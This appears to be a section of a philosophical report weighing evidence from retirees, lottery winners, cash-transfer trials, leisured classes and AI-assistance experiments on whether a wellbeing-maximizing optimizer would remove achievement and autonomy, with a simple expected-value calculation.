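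A pension also provides security. Knabe and Rätzel, whose work Hetschko and colleagues discuss, found that people who had once been unemployed remained less satisfied with their lives after finding jobs, but only because they were more afraid of losing their jobs again. Retired people don't have this fear. The relief of no longer having to find or keep a job may explain part of the gain among the German unemployed, although Hetschko and colleagues tried to allow for the stress of job hunting.

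The loss of a daily routine is a less convincing explanation. Retirees also lose their routine and mostly do well. The German unemployed felt better when they retired, although their routine stayed the same, and the calendars did not help the refugees. A routine might still help people who are severely depressed or have nobody at home to structure their day.

Social status better explains why a week without work troubles a man who is looking for a job but not a man who has retired, and why German men gained more than German women. It explains less about the refugees, whose work was public and done for a respected purpose but had little effect on how they ranked themselves in their communities once the researchers took their family ranking into account.

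Being needed is the explanation that best fits the refugee experiment, and it may also protect many retirees. In the Chinese study, people who looked after grandchildren had fewer depressive symptoms than those who did not, by about 0.28 standard deviations, though healthier and more cheerful grandparents may be more likely to look after children. Being needed is different from achievement, since a grandmother who sits with a sleeping baby is needed but does nothing difficult.

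If the loss of self-authored goods were a large part of what makes unemployment bad, people who give up rewarding work should feel that loss when they retire. Some do, such as the Swedes who were satisfied with their jobs and retired at 69, but the effect was small, and most retirees report no loss. Status, security and being needed therefore explain more of how people feel than achievement does. This evidence does not show whether achievement benefits people in ways they do not feel. Hedonists deny that anything can, and surveys of mood, purpose and life satisfaction cannot prove them wrong.

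Retirees are also an imperfect example of people without self-authored goods. Most have decades of work to look back on, and many still garden, care for sick relatives, restore furniture or volunteer. According to the review *Continuity in Well-Being in the Transition to Retirement*, some studies find people are more likely to start volunteering when they retire, but having volunteered earlier in life is a far better predictor of volunteering. Studies disagree about whether retirees' leisure activities increase, decrease or stay the same. People seem to mostly continue what they already did.

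A retired teacher who grows vegetables has given up one source of achievement and kept another. She still has to dig the beds herself, whereas an optimizer could make even that effort unnecessary. A harder test of the skeptic's claim would look at people who have no job, no projects and nobody to look after, but who are healthy, secure and free of stigma. Such retirees are hard to find, because illness is often the reason people give up all their activities in old age.

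## How lottery winners and leisured classes fare

Young, healthy people who are rich enough not to work should be a better test than retirees in poor health of whether self-authored goods matter. Lottery winners are one such group, because they got their money by luck. Heirs and aristocrats are another, and some of them never had a job they could miss. The evidence on lottery winners is much better, but few of them stopped working.

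### Swedish lottery winners

A lottery prize is a windfall in Portmore's sense, since the winner does little more than buy a ticket. But researchers can't simply compare winners with everyone else, because people who buy more tickets win more often and may also differ in income, health or temperament. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini avoided this problem in *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being* (2018) by comparing only players who had the same chance of winning a given amount.

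The researchers used two Swedish lotteries. Triss is a scratch card whose luckiest buyers go on a television show and draw another ticket that sets their prize. Everyone on the show got there by luck and draws under the same rules, so if one woman wins $20,000 and another wins $500,000, the difference is due to chance. For Kombi, a subscription lottery, they matched each big winner with four non-winners of the same sex and age who held the same number of tickets that month.

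In 2016, 3,362 of these players answered a questionnaire about their lives, a response rate of 69%. The invitation did not mention lotteries, so winners had no special reason to think about their luck. People who had won more were no more likely to reply, and the researchers had settled on their analysis before seeing any answers.

Five to 22 years after the draw, each $100,000 won had raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The gain showed no sign of fading. The estimated effects on happiness (0.016) and mental health (0.013) were too small to distinguish from zero. Stockholm University's summary of the published version reports the same pattern among 3,334 participants.

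The result for happiness agrees with a 1978 study in which Philip Brickman and colleagues compared 22 winners of the Illinois State Lottery with 22 people from the same areas and found no significant difference. When Lindqvist and colleagues converted that finding to their scale, they got 0.014 per $100,000. But the Swedish winners rated their lives as a whole more highly, mainly because they were more satisfied with their finances. They were not significantly more satisfied with their health, friends, relatives or homes, and the evidence that they were happier with their spare time was weak.

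The gain in life satisfaction is also small relative to the prizes. If every dollar had the same effect, it would take about $1.4 million to raise a person's rating by one point, roughly the gap between unemployed and employed Germans before they retired. This estimate extrapolates well beyond most of the prizes, but it again suggests that unemployed people miss more than their wages.

Lindqvist and colleagues compared lottery prizes with ordinary income by treating $100,000 as an extra $6,000 a year for 20 years. The effect on life satisfaction was about as large as the difference they would expect between people whose incomes differed by that amount, but the effect on happiness was only about a third of the expected difference. An objector could argue that happiness rises less because winners miss the pleasure of having earned their money. It seems likelier that cheerful, healthy people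 tend to earn more, which makes income look more important for happiness than it is. If earning the money mattered a great deal, we would also expect winners to give it less weight when they rate their lives, and apparently they don't.

### Whether winners stop working

Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, followed the earnings of about 200,000 Swedish players who were between 21 and 64 when they won. A prize of one million kronor (about $140,000), nearly six years of a typical Swede's disposable income, reduced winners' annual earnings by 5.5%. This was mostly because they worked fewer hours, 1.3 fewer a week on average, and only about 2% left the labor force. Winners were no more likely than other players to change employer or occupation, and their income from self-employment fell, so they do not seem to have used the money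 to find more fulfilling work or start businesses.

Winners may have kept their jobs because they valued them for more than the pay, or because $140,000 is not enough to live on for life. If winners were only waiting until they could afford to stop, we would expect the largest prizes to have disproportionately large effects. Cesarini and colleagues found no clear sign of this. Large prizes reduced earnings slightly less per krona than small ones, though the difference could be due to chance. However, very few prizes were big enough to replace a salary for decades, and a winner who keeps working may be doing so to buy a bigger house rather than to achieve anything.

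Many people in the wellbeing survey had probably stopped work for reasons other than the prize. Respondents were about 60 on average, and half left the question about satisfaction with work blank, which Lindqvist and colleagues attribute to retirement. For the retirees, the prize may mostly have made old age more comfortable.

Winning money also differs from having an optimizer arrange one's life, because a winner still has to decide whether to pay off the mortgage, help her children or travel. Lindqvist and colleagues found that winners typically spent the money slowly and put much of it into safe investments, with little evidence that they squandered it. If anything, the prize gave them more control over their lives. Their greater satisfaction shows that people can benefit from resources they did nothing to earn, but not how they would fare if somebody else also made their decisions.

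### Regular cash payments

Several recent trials have paid people a regular, unconditional income. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on the OpenResearch trial in Texas and Illinois, which gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had low or modest incomes. The larger payment raised the average recipient's household income by about 40%.

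Recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and their labor market participation was 3.9 percentage points lower. They used the extra time mainly for leisure, and spent no more time on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. More of them were interested in starting a business, but the number who did so did not clearly increase. Their wellbeing was higher in the first year, but the difference had faded by the second and disappeared by the end.

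Recipants worked only about 12 minutes a day less, which is hardly enough to change a life much. This result is therefore weak support for an objector who thinks free time does people little good when they have nothing to accomplish in it. Vivalt and colleagues also mention that recipients seemed to value work more than the comparison group did, and to think worse of people without jobs. That would be surprising if working slightly less had taught them that they could do without work.

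A German trial had much better results. The charity Mein Grundeinkommen paid 107 people €1,200 a month for three years from 2021, while 1,580 others served as a comparison group (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025, *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency*). All the participants were aged 21 to 40 and, at the start, lived alone on below-average incomes. The payments raised recipients' life satisfaction by 0.43 standard deviations, their mental health by 0.31 and their sense of purpose by 0.25. On a combined measure of all three, an average of 91% of the gain remained 6 and 18 months after the last payment.

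Again, hardly anyone stopped working. Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Basic income and labor supply*, found the same employment rate in both groups. Recipients reported working about 1.3 fewer hours a week, and about 3% of them moved to part-time jobs. A similar share took up education or training. The rise in recipients' sense of purpose is therefore weak evidence about life without work.

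The German recipients also felt more autonomous. In WU Vienna's *Basic Income* (2026), Susann Fiedler, one of the researchers, says that even the option of leaving a job changes how people experience it. On Hurka's account, that option gives people more actual autonomy as well as the feeling of it. A woman who stays in her job when she could afford to resign has made a choice that her colleague with no savings has not. But the trial measured only whether people felt autonomous, so it cannot show that the actual control also benefited them.

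Bohmann and colleagues suggest that the American payments did less because recipients had to share them with their households, which averaged three people. German recipients could decide alone how to spend the money, and they had better health insurance and a stronger welfare state. They saved about a third of the money, slept more, and spent an extra 1.3 hours a week with friends. Such changes might explain why the benefits outlasted the payments. An objector will point out that recipients chose these changes themselves.

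The German results are still hard to reconcile with the Swedish ones. The German effect on life satisfaction was more than eleven times that of a $100,000 Swedish lottery prize, for roughly half as much money. Bohmann and colleagues argue that people get used to regular payments less easily than to a lump sum. But some Triss winners received their prizes in monthly installments lasting 10 to 50 years, and only the lump-sum winners showed a clear gain. With so few German recipients, chance may have made the effect look larger than it was. Disappointment in the comparison group, who knew they had missed out on the money, could also have inflated it, though the researchers think this is unlikely to explain the results.

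People who already have a project may use the money differently. Ireland paid 2,000 artists €325 a week, according to The Journal's *Basic income scheme makes artists happier and work harder, report finds*. Sanders and Piggott (2026) confirm in *What happens when you give artists free money?* that the scheme was a randomized trial. The Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts* announced that, after two years, recipients were spending 11 more hours a week on their art than artists who did not receive the payments. Novara Media's *Ireland's Basic Income for Artists Has Been a Runaway Success* adds that they spent 3.5 fewer hours on other work and had made 3.9 more pieces in the previous six months.

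The extra time for art was three times what the artists saved on other work, so most of it must have come from elsewhere, such as their leisure. They had been short of money and time for something they wanted to do, and once they had more of both, they chose more difficult work. They were also more satisfied with their lives and less anxious, but we cannot tell how much of this came from making art and how much from being able to pay the rent. The artists also reported their hours themselves, and they had a reason to look productive while the government was deciding the future of the scheme.

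| Payment | Change in weekly work | Change in wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish lottery prize of about $140,000 | 1.3 hours less | Slightly higher life satisfaction, no clear change in happiness |
| $1,000 a month in the United States | 1 to 2 hours less | Higher in the first year only |
| €1,200 a month in Germany | About 1.3 hours less | Much higher, and still higher 18 months after the payments ended |
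| €325 a week for Irish artists | 11 hours more art, 3.5 hours less other work | Higher life satisfaction, less anxiety |

In poorer countries, cash payments can even increase the amount people work. Knight (2026), in *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*, reproduces the abstract of an analysis of 115 studies, which found that unconditional payments improved psychological wellbeing and raised both income and labor supply. For example, a farmer who can afford a second cow has more work to do. These programs are good evidence that relieving poverty helps people, but they provide very little evidence about leisure.

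### The idle rich

The British economist John Maynard Keynes expected everyone to face the problem of leisure eventually. In his 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren", he predicted that living standards in the richer countries would rise four- to eightfold within a century, and that people might then share out the remaining work in 15-hour weeks. He saw the wealthy as early examples of this way of life and found them "very depressing", because in his opinion most people with a private income and no duties or ties had failed badly at living well. He thought later generations would manage better with practice.

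Keynes relied on his impressions of other people, and a bored heir may be more noticeable than a contented one who stays at home. His mention of duties and ties also suggests that the idle rich lacked something other than achievement, perhaps the feeling of being needed that seemed to help the Rohingya refugees.

Living standards have risen about as much as Keynes predicted, but the 15-hour week he also predicted has not arrived. One reason may be that when people become richer, they take most of the benefit as things to buy and only a little as free time. Cesarini and colleagues estimate that over the rest of her working life, the average Swedish lottery winner gives up after-tax earnings worth only about 8% of her prize.

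The American economist Thorstein Veblen argued in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) that the rich value leisure largely because it proves that they don't need to work. Since nobody can watch a gentleman being idle all day, he needs evidence of his leisure, such as perfect manners, a knowledge of dead languages or a stable of racehorses. These impress people because they take a great deal of time or money to acquire and have little practical use.

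Skeptics can also draw on Veblen to argue that people who admire such accomplishments are really admiring the wealth behind them. But a man who learns Latin to impress his neighbors still has to learn it, so on Bradford's account he has achieved something whatever his motive, and he may come to love Virgil as he learns.

Veblen also thought that people have an "instinct of workmanship", which makes them dislike futile effort. Since the leisure class looked down on useful labor, its members satisfied this instinct with charities, committees and elaborate social duties, many of which accomplished very little. If Veblen is right, even people whose status depended on not working needed to feel that they were getting something done. This gives the objector some support, but only for the claim that people want to accomplish things, and a hedonist can say that committees kept the rich from being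 bored.

### Aristocrats as a test case

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks how people could live well once technology had solved every practical problem. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* quotes, he suggests that a person's 162,330th cup of tea, on her 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one she drank a century earlier. Bramble, who holds that repeated pleasures add nothing to wellbeing, would have to disagree.

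The reviewer illustrates Bostrom's point with a stereotypical British aristocrat who reads the paper, drinks tea, walks his dog, plays snooker or cricket, reads Jane Austen by the fire and goes to bed. The reviewer thinks this man is probably quite happy. He is a better example for the skeptic than Crisp's oyster because his life is recognizably human and many readers would be glad to have it. If his life goes nearly as well as that of a hard-working novelist, achievement is worth less than its admirers claim.

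But the aristocrat still does a good deal for himself. He chooses how to spend the day and plays the snooker himself, so he has autonomy even though he achieves little. He is also imaginary, so the example is evidence only of what readers find attractive.

Many real aristocrats were much busier. British members of Parliament received no salary until 1911, so for a long time the country was governed largely by people with other sources of income. Charles Darwin lived mainly on family money and investments, never needed a paid job, and spent eight years studying barnacles. Lives like his are good evidence that a person can do without employment, but they can't show that a person can do without achievement, because Darwin achieved so much.

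The historical record makes this problem worse. We know about Darwin because he wrote *On the Origin of Species*, but we are unlikely to know whether a neighbor with the same income enjoyed doing nothing for 40 years. Letters and diaries help a little, but people who write long diaries are not typical of the idle either.

Some leisured people did leave complaints. Florence Nightingale came from a wealthy English family, and before she became famous as a nurse, she wrote an essay called "Cassandra" about the lives of women like herself. She argued that society gave them nothing serious to do with their intelligence and energy. Her complaint resembles the objection to optimizer-delivered wellbeing, since she lived in comfort and still thought her life was going to waste. However, her family had also opposed her wish to become a nurse, so she lacked freedom as well as an occupation. She was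 also exceptionally ambitious, and other leisured women may have minded less.

No one surveyed the Georgian gentry about their life satisfaction, and a modern sample of a few thousand people will include hardly anyone who has lived entirely on inherited money. Evidence from oil-rich states is also limited. Kuwait and Qatar support their citizens generously, but many citizens have government jobs, and averages for the whole population include very large numbers of foreign workers. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund, but in 2019 this was only $1,606. Bernhard and colleagues cite research finding that the dividend had no effect on employment and raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points.

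Like the beneficiaries of an optimizer, aristocrats had other people do most things for them. Servants cooked their meals and raised their children. A landowner who hired Capability Brown, the eighteenth-century landscape designer, to lay out his park was in Clara's position with respect to the park. Few of us would pity him for that, which suggests that a person can leave most things in her life to others without losing much. But the landowner also had power over his servants and a higher rank than nearly everyone he met, and an optimizer could not give those advantages to everybody. He also rode, read and argued with his sons himself, so we cannot infer from his life how he would have fared if servants had done those things for him too.

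## Whether an optimizer would remove these goods, and how much that would cost

According to premise (4) of the objection, an optimizer that delivers wellbeing would remove self-authored goods. Whether it would depends on how much it leaves for people to do and on what it is trying to maximize. For example, people could still garden if an optimizer looked after the world's parks, just as a landowner who hired the landscape designer Capability Brown could still have gardened.

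### Shallow and deep redundancy

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a "post-instrumental" condition in which nobody needs to make an effort for any practical purpose. Chace explains the distinction behind this idea in a review of the book. Under *shallow redundancy*, machines do everything people now do for money, but better, faster and more cheaply. A few jobs might survive because customers want a conscious being to do them, at least until there are conscious machines. People without jobs can still paint, play music or do unpaid work they enjoy.

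Under *deep redundancy*, no practical purpose requires human effort, not even self-improvement or leisure. Hammerton (2024) mentions two of Bostrom's examples in a review of *Deep Utopia*. Tiny robots could condition a person's body while she sleeps, so she would not need to exercise, and an AI could edit new knowledge into her brain, so she would not need to study. Even raising children might become redundant. Cuthbertson quotes Bostrom's suggestion, in *AI and the meaning of life*, that parents might slightly harm their child whenever they looked after it themselves, because a machine would do it better.

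Suppose a machine takes over a man's job teaching French. He decides to learn Italian in his free time, which he can do only by studying. Under deep redundancy, he could wake up one morning speaking Italian. He could still choose to study, but he would need a reason other than wanting to know the language.

Evidence about people without jobs is therefore more informative about shallow redundancy than about deep redundancy. According to a review on the blog Bayesian Investor, Bostrom points out that retirement and the absence of child labor are forms of unemployment that nobody regards as a failure. That is a fair comparison for a world without jobs. But retirees who want tomatoes or a stronger back still have to dig or exercise, and most lottery winners kept working. Their contentment may depend on the tasks they have left, so it doesn't show that people would be content with no tasks at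 all.

In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compares practical needs to the exoskeleton that gives an insect its shape. He asks whether people's lives would still have any structure without such needs, or whether people would just become "contented pleasure blobs". But deep redundancy only makes effort unnecessary, as helicopters make it unnecessary to climb a mountain to reach the top. Premise (4) also requires that people would stop making an effort, or that the system would stop them.

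### When AI does part of a task

Nobody lives in deep redundancy yet, but researchers have studied what happens when AI takes over part of what a person would otherwise do herself. For *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) asked 470 American adults to write about their past year. Some, chosen at random, then wrote three personal goals. The others typed out, word for word, three goals that a language model had written based on their account of the year.

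The goals the model wrote were more specific and easier to measure than those people wrote themselves, and both human and AI raters scored them higher. But people felt less ownership of the model's goals and were less committed to them. In a follow-up survey two weeks later, 73% of respondents who had written their own goals had acted on at least two of them, compared with 47% of those who had received theirs from the model.

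The model had only people's answers to questions about the previous year, and those questions did not mention goals. People who received its goals agreed less strongly that the goals reflected what they truly wanted, so some of the goals may have suited them badly. They also could not edit the goals. A system with detailed information about Clara might suggest goals that she would gladly adopt. The experiment still shows that a goal can seem excellent and fail to motivate the person meant to pursue it.

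Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI on one day and another with AI on the next. On the second day, one group could only approve or reject what the AI produced. A second group came up with the idea and outline, and the AI wrote the text. A third worked with the AI throughout. Students who could only approve or reject were less satisfied and expressed less pride in their stories than the other two groups. They also found the process less flexible than writing alone. The other two groups didn't report this loss of flexibility, although the AI did much of their writing too.

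This suggests that people can hand over much of a task and still feel that the result is theirs. However, the approve-or-reject group's stories were worse, which may partly explain why that group felt less pride. The groups did not differ significantly in how much their satisfaction had changed since the first day. The students used ChatGPT 3.5, which is far less capable than current systems.

Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, asked people to recall one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. In the second of their three studies, 250 British adults said they had felt less authentic and enjoyed themselves less when working with AI. They also reported slightly more guilt, though very little in either case. The table gives average answers from all three papers:

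| Measure, on a scale from 1 to 7 | Without AI | With AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership of personal goals | 6.22 | 4.19 | Chi and colleagues |
| Commitment to the goals | 6.05 | 4.53 | Chi and colleagues |
| Flexibility in writing a story (approve-or-reject group) | 5.10 | 4.31 | Hosanagar and Ahn |
| Feeling authentic in creative work | 6.21 | 4.97 | Carson and colleagues |
| Positive feelings during creative work | 5.47 | 4.56 | Carson and colleagues |
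| Intrinsic motivation for creative work | 4.81 | 4.21 | Carson and colleagues |

Carson and colleagues also asked how much effort and how much love the work contained. The difference in love accounted for much more of the loss of authenticity than the difference in effort, so people were probably not just valuing work more because it took more effort. But participants chose which works to describe, and people may mostly use AI for work they care less about. In the first study, 20 people described a craft or hobby project they had made alone, and only four described one made with AI.

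Handing over one task to AI may also make people less motivated on the next. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments with 3,562 participants, in which AI improved people's work on professional tasks such as drafting emails. When people went on to a task without AI, their intrinsic motivation fell by 11% and their boredom rose by 20%, according to Fortune (2025). Perhaps they felt deprived of the help.

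Research on education is more encouraging. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites reviews and experiments in which AI increased students' motivation. In *From AI dependence to reflective collaboration*, students said their work still felt like their own if they had set the goals, judged the AI's suggestions and revised the text in their own words. A student has a better chance of doing the next proof herself if a tutor explains this one than if a system hands it to her finished.

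These results concern people's feelings, so they provide little evidence about whether authorship is good in itself. They do suggest that people currently lose some enjoyment when they hand over a whole task, so even a system designed to maximize only enjoyment would have a reason to leave them some of the work.

### A life of games

An optimizer that can write novels could leave Clara to write hers and produce one only when someone asked. Nobody would suffer from having one fewer novel. But it would be monstrous to leave a disease uncured so that Ines and Tom could find the cure, because their patients would suffer in the meantime. A considerate optimizer would therefore leave people the tasks in which delay and failure do little harm to anyone else. Many of these tasks are games or resemble games.

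In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole, but she accepts a rule against carrying it there so that she can play golf. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine also works inefficiently, but he isn't playing, since he would much rather have the machine. Suits imagined a utopia in which people can have anything they need on request. One inhabitant could order houses by telepathy but builds them by carpentry because it takes more skill. Suits concluded that playing games would be everyone's main activity there, and therefore that it is the supreme good.

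Thomas Hurka defends a more modest claim in his half of Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good*. He thinks playing a good game is valuable because it is difficult, and that loving the difficulty for its own sake is a further good. He also suggests a simple way to score achievements. Each goal a person achieves is worth one point, plus one for every other goal she achieved as a means to it.

Suppose Ruth works out four subplots, uses them to complete the two halves of her story, and so finishes her novel. The subplots are worth 1 point each, the halves 3 each and the novel 7, for a total of 17. Seven unconnected goals would be worth only 7. If Clara orders a novel from the system, she achieves at most one goal, with nothing beneath it, so she scores at most 1. Ruth's score does not depend on whether anybody needed her to write the book, so it would be just as high under deep redundancy.

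However, Hurka thinks that an achievement is better if what it produces is good. We rightly admire Nelson Mandela more than a chess champion, even if their activities were equally difficult. People in Suits's utopia could go through the procedures of farming or medicine, but if a button would produce the food or the cure, they would lack the good of really feeding or curing someone. Hurka compares this to G. E. Moore's remark that the best possible world could not contain compassion for real pain. Few people would keep pain in the world so that others could feel compassion, and Hurka allows that a utopia of games might be better on balance than any world in which people still had useful work.

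Philosophers disagree about whether achievement is what makes games worth playing. Tasioulas replies to Hurka that the main good in games is play itself. According to *Games and the Good Life*, which criticizes both of them, Tasioulas thinks achievement in a game has value only because playing is independently good. If so, a relaxed game of cards may be worth as much as a championship, and deep redundancy is less of a threat. C. Thi Nguyen thinks much of the value of games lies in experiencing aesthetic qualities, such as the elegance of one's own solution. Hurka accepts that such experiences are worth having but doubts that they explain as much of the value of games as difficult achievement does. The disagreement matters here because an optimizer might be able to supply the experiences without the game.

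John Danaher argues for a life of play in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He expects machines to take over more of the work of solving important problems, and he thinks people would do better to turn to games and other low-stakes activities than to try to keep up by merging with the machines. They could still develop skills, show courage and generosity, and choose among many kinds of communities. This would preserve most of what Bradford values in achievement and a good deal of autonomy. It offers less to people like Lee Sedol, who may want to be the best, or to a doctor who went into medicine because patients needed her.

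Suits raises a similar worry near the end of his book, where the Grasshopper fears that many people would not think their lives worth living unless they believed they were doing something useful. They might even persuade themselves that their handmade houses were better than the ones machines could supply.

### Artificial purpose and staged achievements

Bostrom calls a goal that someone adopts to have something to do an *artificial purpose*, and uses golf as an example. Under deep redundancy, a person's goal would have to include the condition that she may not ask the AI to achieve it for her. A system could also design tasks to suit each person's abilities. The objection is that an achievement staged for one's benefit is hollow, but whether this is true depends on what the system has staged.

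If the optimizer has fixed the result, the objection is right. A girl whose father lets her win at chess has not beaten him. If a system secretly steadied a climber's feet and would never have let her fail, much of the credit for reaching the summit would belong to the system. She would be like Maya, whose decisions could not have changed where she ended up.

It seems harmless, however, for someone else to design the obstacles. People who set crosswords and examinations already know the answers, but solving a hard one is still an achievement. Climbing walls exist only so that people can climb them. If a system built one with a mat below and let people fall, climbing it would still be an achievement.

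Artificial stakes are more troubling. If one person arranges to be miserable unless a friend climbs Everest, the friend can make a real difference by climbing it. Astral Codex Ten calls this sort of solution "a little gimmicky". The climb only prevents a harm that somebody created so that it could be prevented, much as a fire brigade might put out fires it had set.

But some purposes that machines cannot take over arise naturally, without anyone inventing them to keep people busy. A couple may want their friend to write his wedding speech himself, a traditional ceremony may require people to perform it, and a grandmother may have hoped that her grandchildren would remember her. Bostrom expects many of the remaining purposes to come from relationships and traditions. He admits that this depends on people still wanting one another's company when AI companions might be more charming.

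Astral Codex Ten's reviewer also doubts that sport would survive. If scientists could predict from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly how much he would lift, the competition would hold few surprises. On Bradford's account, the lift would be as much of an achievement as before, because it would be just as difficult. The competition would lose its suspense, which matters to a hedonist too.

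Some climbers might feel that climbing Everest doesn't count unless they could die doing it. Bostrom briefly suggests zones where the system will not intervene. The reviewer asks what should happen if someone falls into a crevasse there and shouts that she regrets her choice. If the system rescues her, the danger was never quite real, but if it doesn't, it lets someone die who wants to live and whom it could easily save. Most people could avoid this dilemma by choosing a challenge that doesn't risk their lives, such as chess.

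### What the system maximizes

Hedonists can reply that, because of the paradox of hedonism, a system optimizing for people's enjoyment of life would give them difficult things to pursue for their own sake. The experiments with AI assistance give this some support. But the reply works only if effort is the best available way to produce enjoyment.

Suppose that writing gives Ruth 7 units of enjoyment an hour, and that the system can give her at most 5 in any other way. The system will encourage her to write. Now suppose that it learns to act on her brain directly and can give her 50. If she can't have both, the system now has a reason to end her writing, even though its objective hasn't changed.

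Perhaps she could have both, with the system adding the 50 units while she writes. It would then have no reason to stop her, but also no reason to prefer her novel to anything else she might do. Chace describes an example that Bostrom takes from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. A character called Peer has rewired his brain to delight in carving perfect chair legs, and he has carved hundreds of thousands of them. Peer is never bored, though Bostrom thinks his life is boring. If carving chair legs or writing novels reduced the pleasure even slightly, or used resources that could produce more of it, a system that maximized felt satisfaction would stop both.

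A hedonist can accept this and say that Ruth would be better off. Bostrom suggests that pleasure might be the most important thing in a utopia, and that people who look down on it might change their minds if they tried what advanced technology could provide. They might, but heroin can change people's minds too, so the change alone would not show that they had been wrong. Hedonists also cannot promise both that a machine could supply all of a person's wellbeing and that it would always leave her something difficult to do. Bramble's version of hedonism, on which only new kinds of pleasure have value, does not help much, because the machine could also produce the variety directly.

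Other objectives would lead to different results:

| What the system maximizes | What it would leave people to do |
|---|---|
| Felt satisfaction | Difficult things, while they remain the best source of enjoyment |
| People's ratings of their lives | Nothing in particular, if it can persuade them to give a 10 |
| Satisfied desires, including new ones that it creates | Whatever it makes them want, which will probably be easy to supply |
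| Satisfaction of the desires people already have | Whatever they now want to do for themselves |
| A list of goods that includes achievement and autonomy | Difficult tasks and real decisions, if these count for enough |

An optimizer can remove achievement even if its objective counts achievement as a good. Suppose the objective gives 10 points for an hour of direct pleasure and 9 for an hour of writing (7 for enjoyment and 2 for achievement). A system that maximizes the total will leave Clara no time to write. If the designers double the points for achievement, an hour of writing is worth 11, and the system will have her write all day. To get a mixture, they could make each further hour of the same activity count for less, or guarantee a minimum of each good. They would also have to stop the system from pushing Clara into writing, since that would reduce her autonomy.

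### Weighing the loss

Bostrom suggests that even if life in such a world lacked some kinds of meaning, its other goods might make up for this. People could have intense pleasure, a deeper appreciation of beauty, and engaging challenges that used all their abilities. Hammerton objects that Bostrom does not defend any account of how to weigh different sources of value against one another. Without one, we cannot tell whether these other goods would be enough.

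A simple calculation can at least show what the answer depends on. Assume the following:

- There is a 30% chance that self-authored goods benefit people in themselves.
- If they do, they make up 20% of the value of a full life. Enjoyment, health, company and everything else that the system can supply make up the other 80%.
- Leaving room for self-authored goods costs a person 5% of what the system could otherwise supply.

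Suppose a full life is worth 100 points whether or not self-authored goods matter. If the system supplies everything and leaves no room for these goods, a person's life is worth 80 points if they matter and 100 if they don't. Given the 30% chance that they matter, the expected value is 94. If the system leaves room, her life is worth 96 points if they matter (20 plus 95% of 80) and 95 if they don't, for an expected value of 95.3. Leaving room is slightly better, even though self-authored goods probably don't matter.

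In general, let *p* be the chance that these goods matter and *s* their share of a full life. Leaving room is worthwhile as long as it costs less than *ps* / (1 − *ps*) of the other goods. When *p* and *s* are small, this is roughly *p* times *s*. The next table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumptions | Supply everything | Leave room | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 94.0 | 95.3 | 6.4% |
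| 10% chance that these goods matter | 98.0 | 95.1 | 2.0% |
| 60% chance | 88.0 | 95.6 | 13.6% |
| 5% of a full life | 98.5 | 95.1 | 1.5% |
| 50% of a full life | 85.0 | 95.8 | 17.6% |
| Leaving room costs 1% | 94.0 | 99.1 | 6.4% |
| Leaving room costs 20% | 94.0 | 81.2 | 6.4% |

Leaving room for these goods is worthwhile as insurance if it reduces pleasure by 1%, but not if it reduces it by 20%. At present it may not reduce pleasure at all, because people enjoy many of the difficult things they do. The loss would grow if the system could produce far more pleasure than any activity. If a person had to give up all such pleasure for one waking hour in sixteen, she would lose about 6% of it, which is near the limit in the first row. Giving it up for an eight-hour working day would mean losing 50%, which exceeds the limit in every row. If the pleasure could accompany her work, she might lose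 hardly any.

Nobody has measured any of these numbers. Someone who agrees with Nozick might put the share at 50%, while someone impressed by the contented aristocrat might put it at 5%. The calculation also assumes that a full life is worth the same whichever theory is true, which a hedonist may see no reason to accept. We also don't know whether self-authored goods would keep the same share. If they stayed at 20 points while the system increased everything else from 80 to 800, they would make up only 2.4% of the total. This is the best case for Bostrom's suggestion that other riches might compensate. Even then, a 30% chance of gaining 20 points would still be worth 6 points, though those points would be a much smaller part of what people had.

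### Suffering and irreversible choices

The people in this example already have good lives. Suppose instead that a woman in constant pain has a life worth 10 points a year. An optimizer could raise this to 94 immediately, or to 95.3 after spending ten years working out how to leave room for self-authored goods. If she has 40 years to live, acting immediately gives her 3,760 points and waiting gives her 2,959. Achievement would have to be enormously valuable to justify the delay, and she would have little chance to achieve anything during those ten years.

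Bostrom says that getting rid of the bad things in human and animal life might be reason enough to want a utopia, apart from any good it could add. Relieving suffering rarely requires a system to take over people's lives. If Jones's depression had been treated, he would still have had to write his novel himself. A cure for malaria would deprive a few researchers of a possible achievement, but it would save hundreds of thousands of people a year, many of them small children who have hardly begun to do anything for themselves.

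The calculation also assumes that people can revisit their choice later. They may not be able to if the system has changed what they want, or if they have forgotten how to do things without it. Wu and colleagues found that people's motivation dropped after they had used AI, which is a very mild example, and the drop may not last. But a society in which nobody had written, farmed or governed for a century would find it hard to start again, and few of its members might want to.

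This strengthens the case for leaving room at first. In the row with a 10% chance that self-authored goods matter, supplying everything was better by 2.9 points. But suppose people discover after one generation whether these goods matter. If they left room at first, they can then choose the better arrangement, and each later generation can expect 99.6 points. If they let the system supply everything and can't go back, each later generation can expect only 98. The difference of 1.6 points per generation makes up for the initial loss after two more generations.

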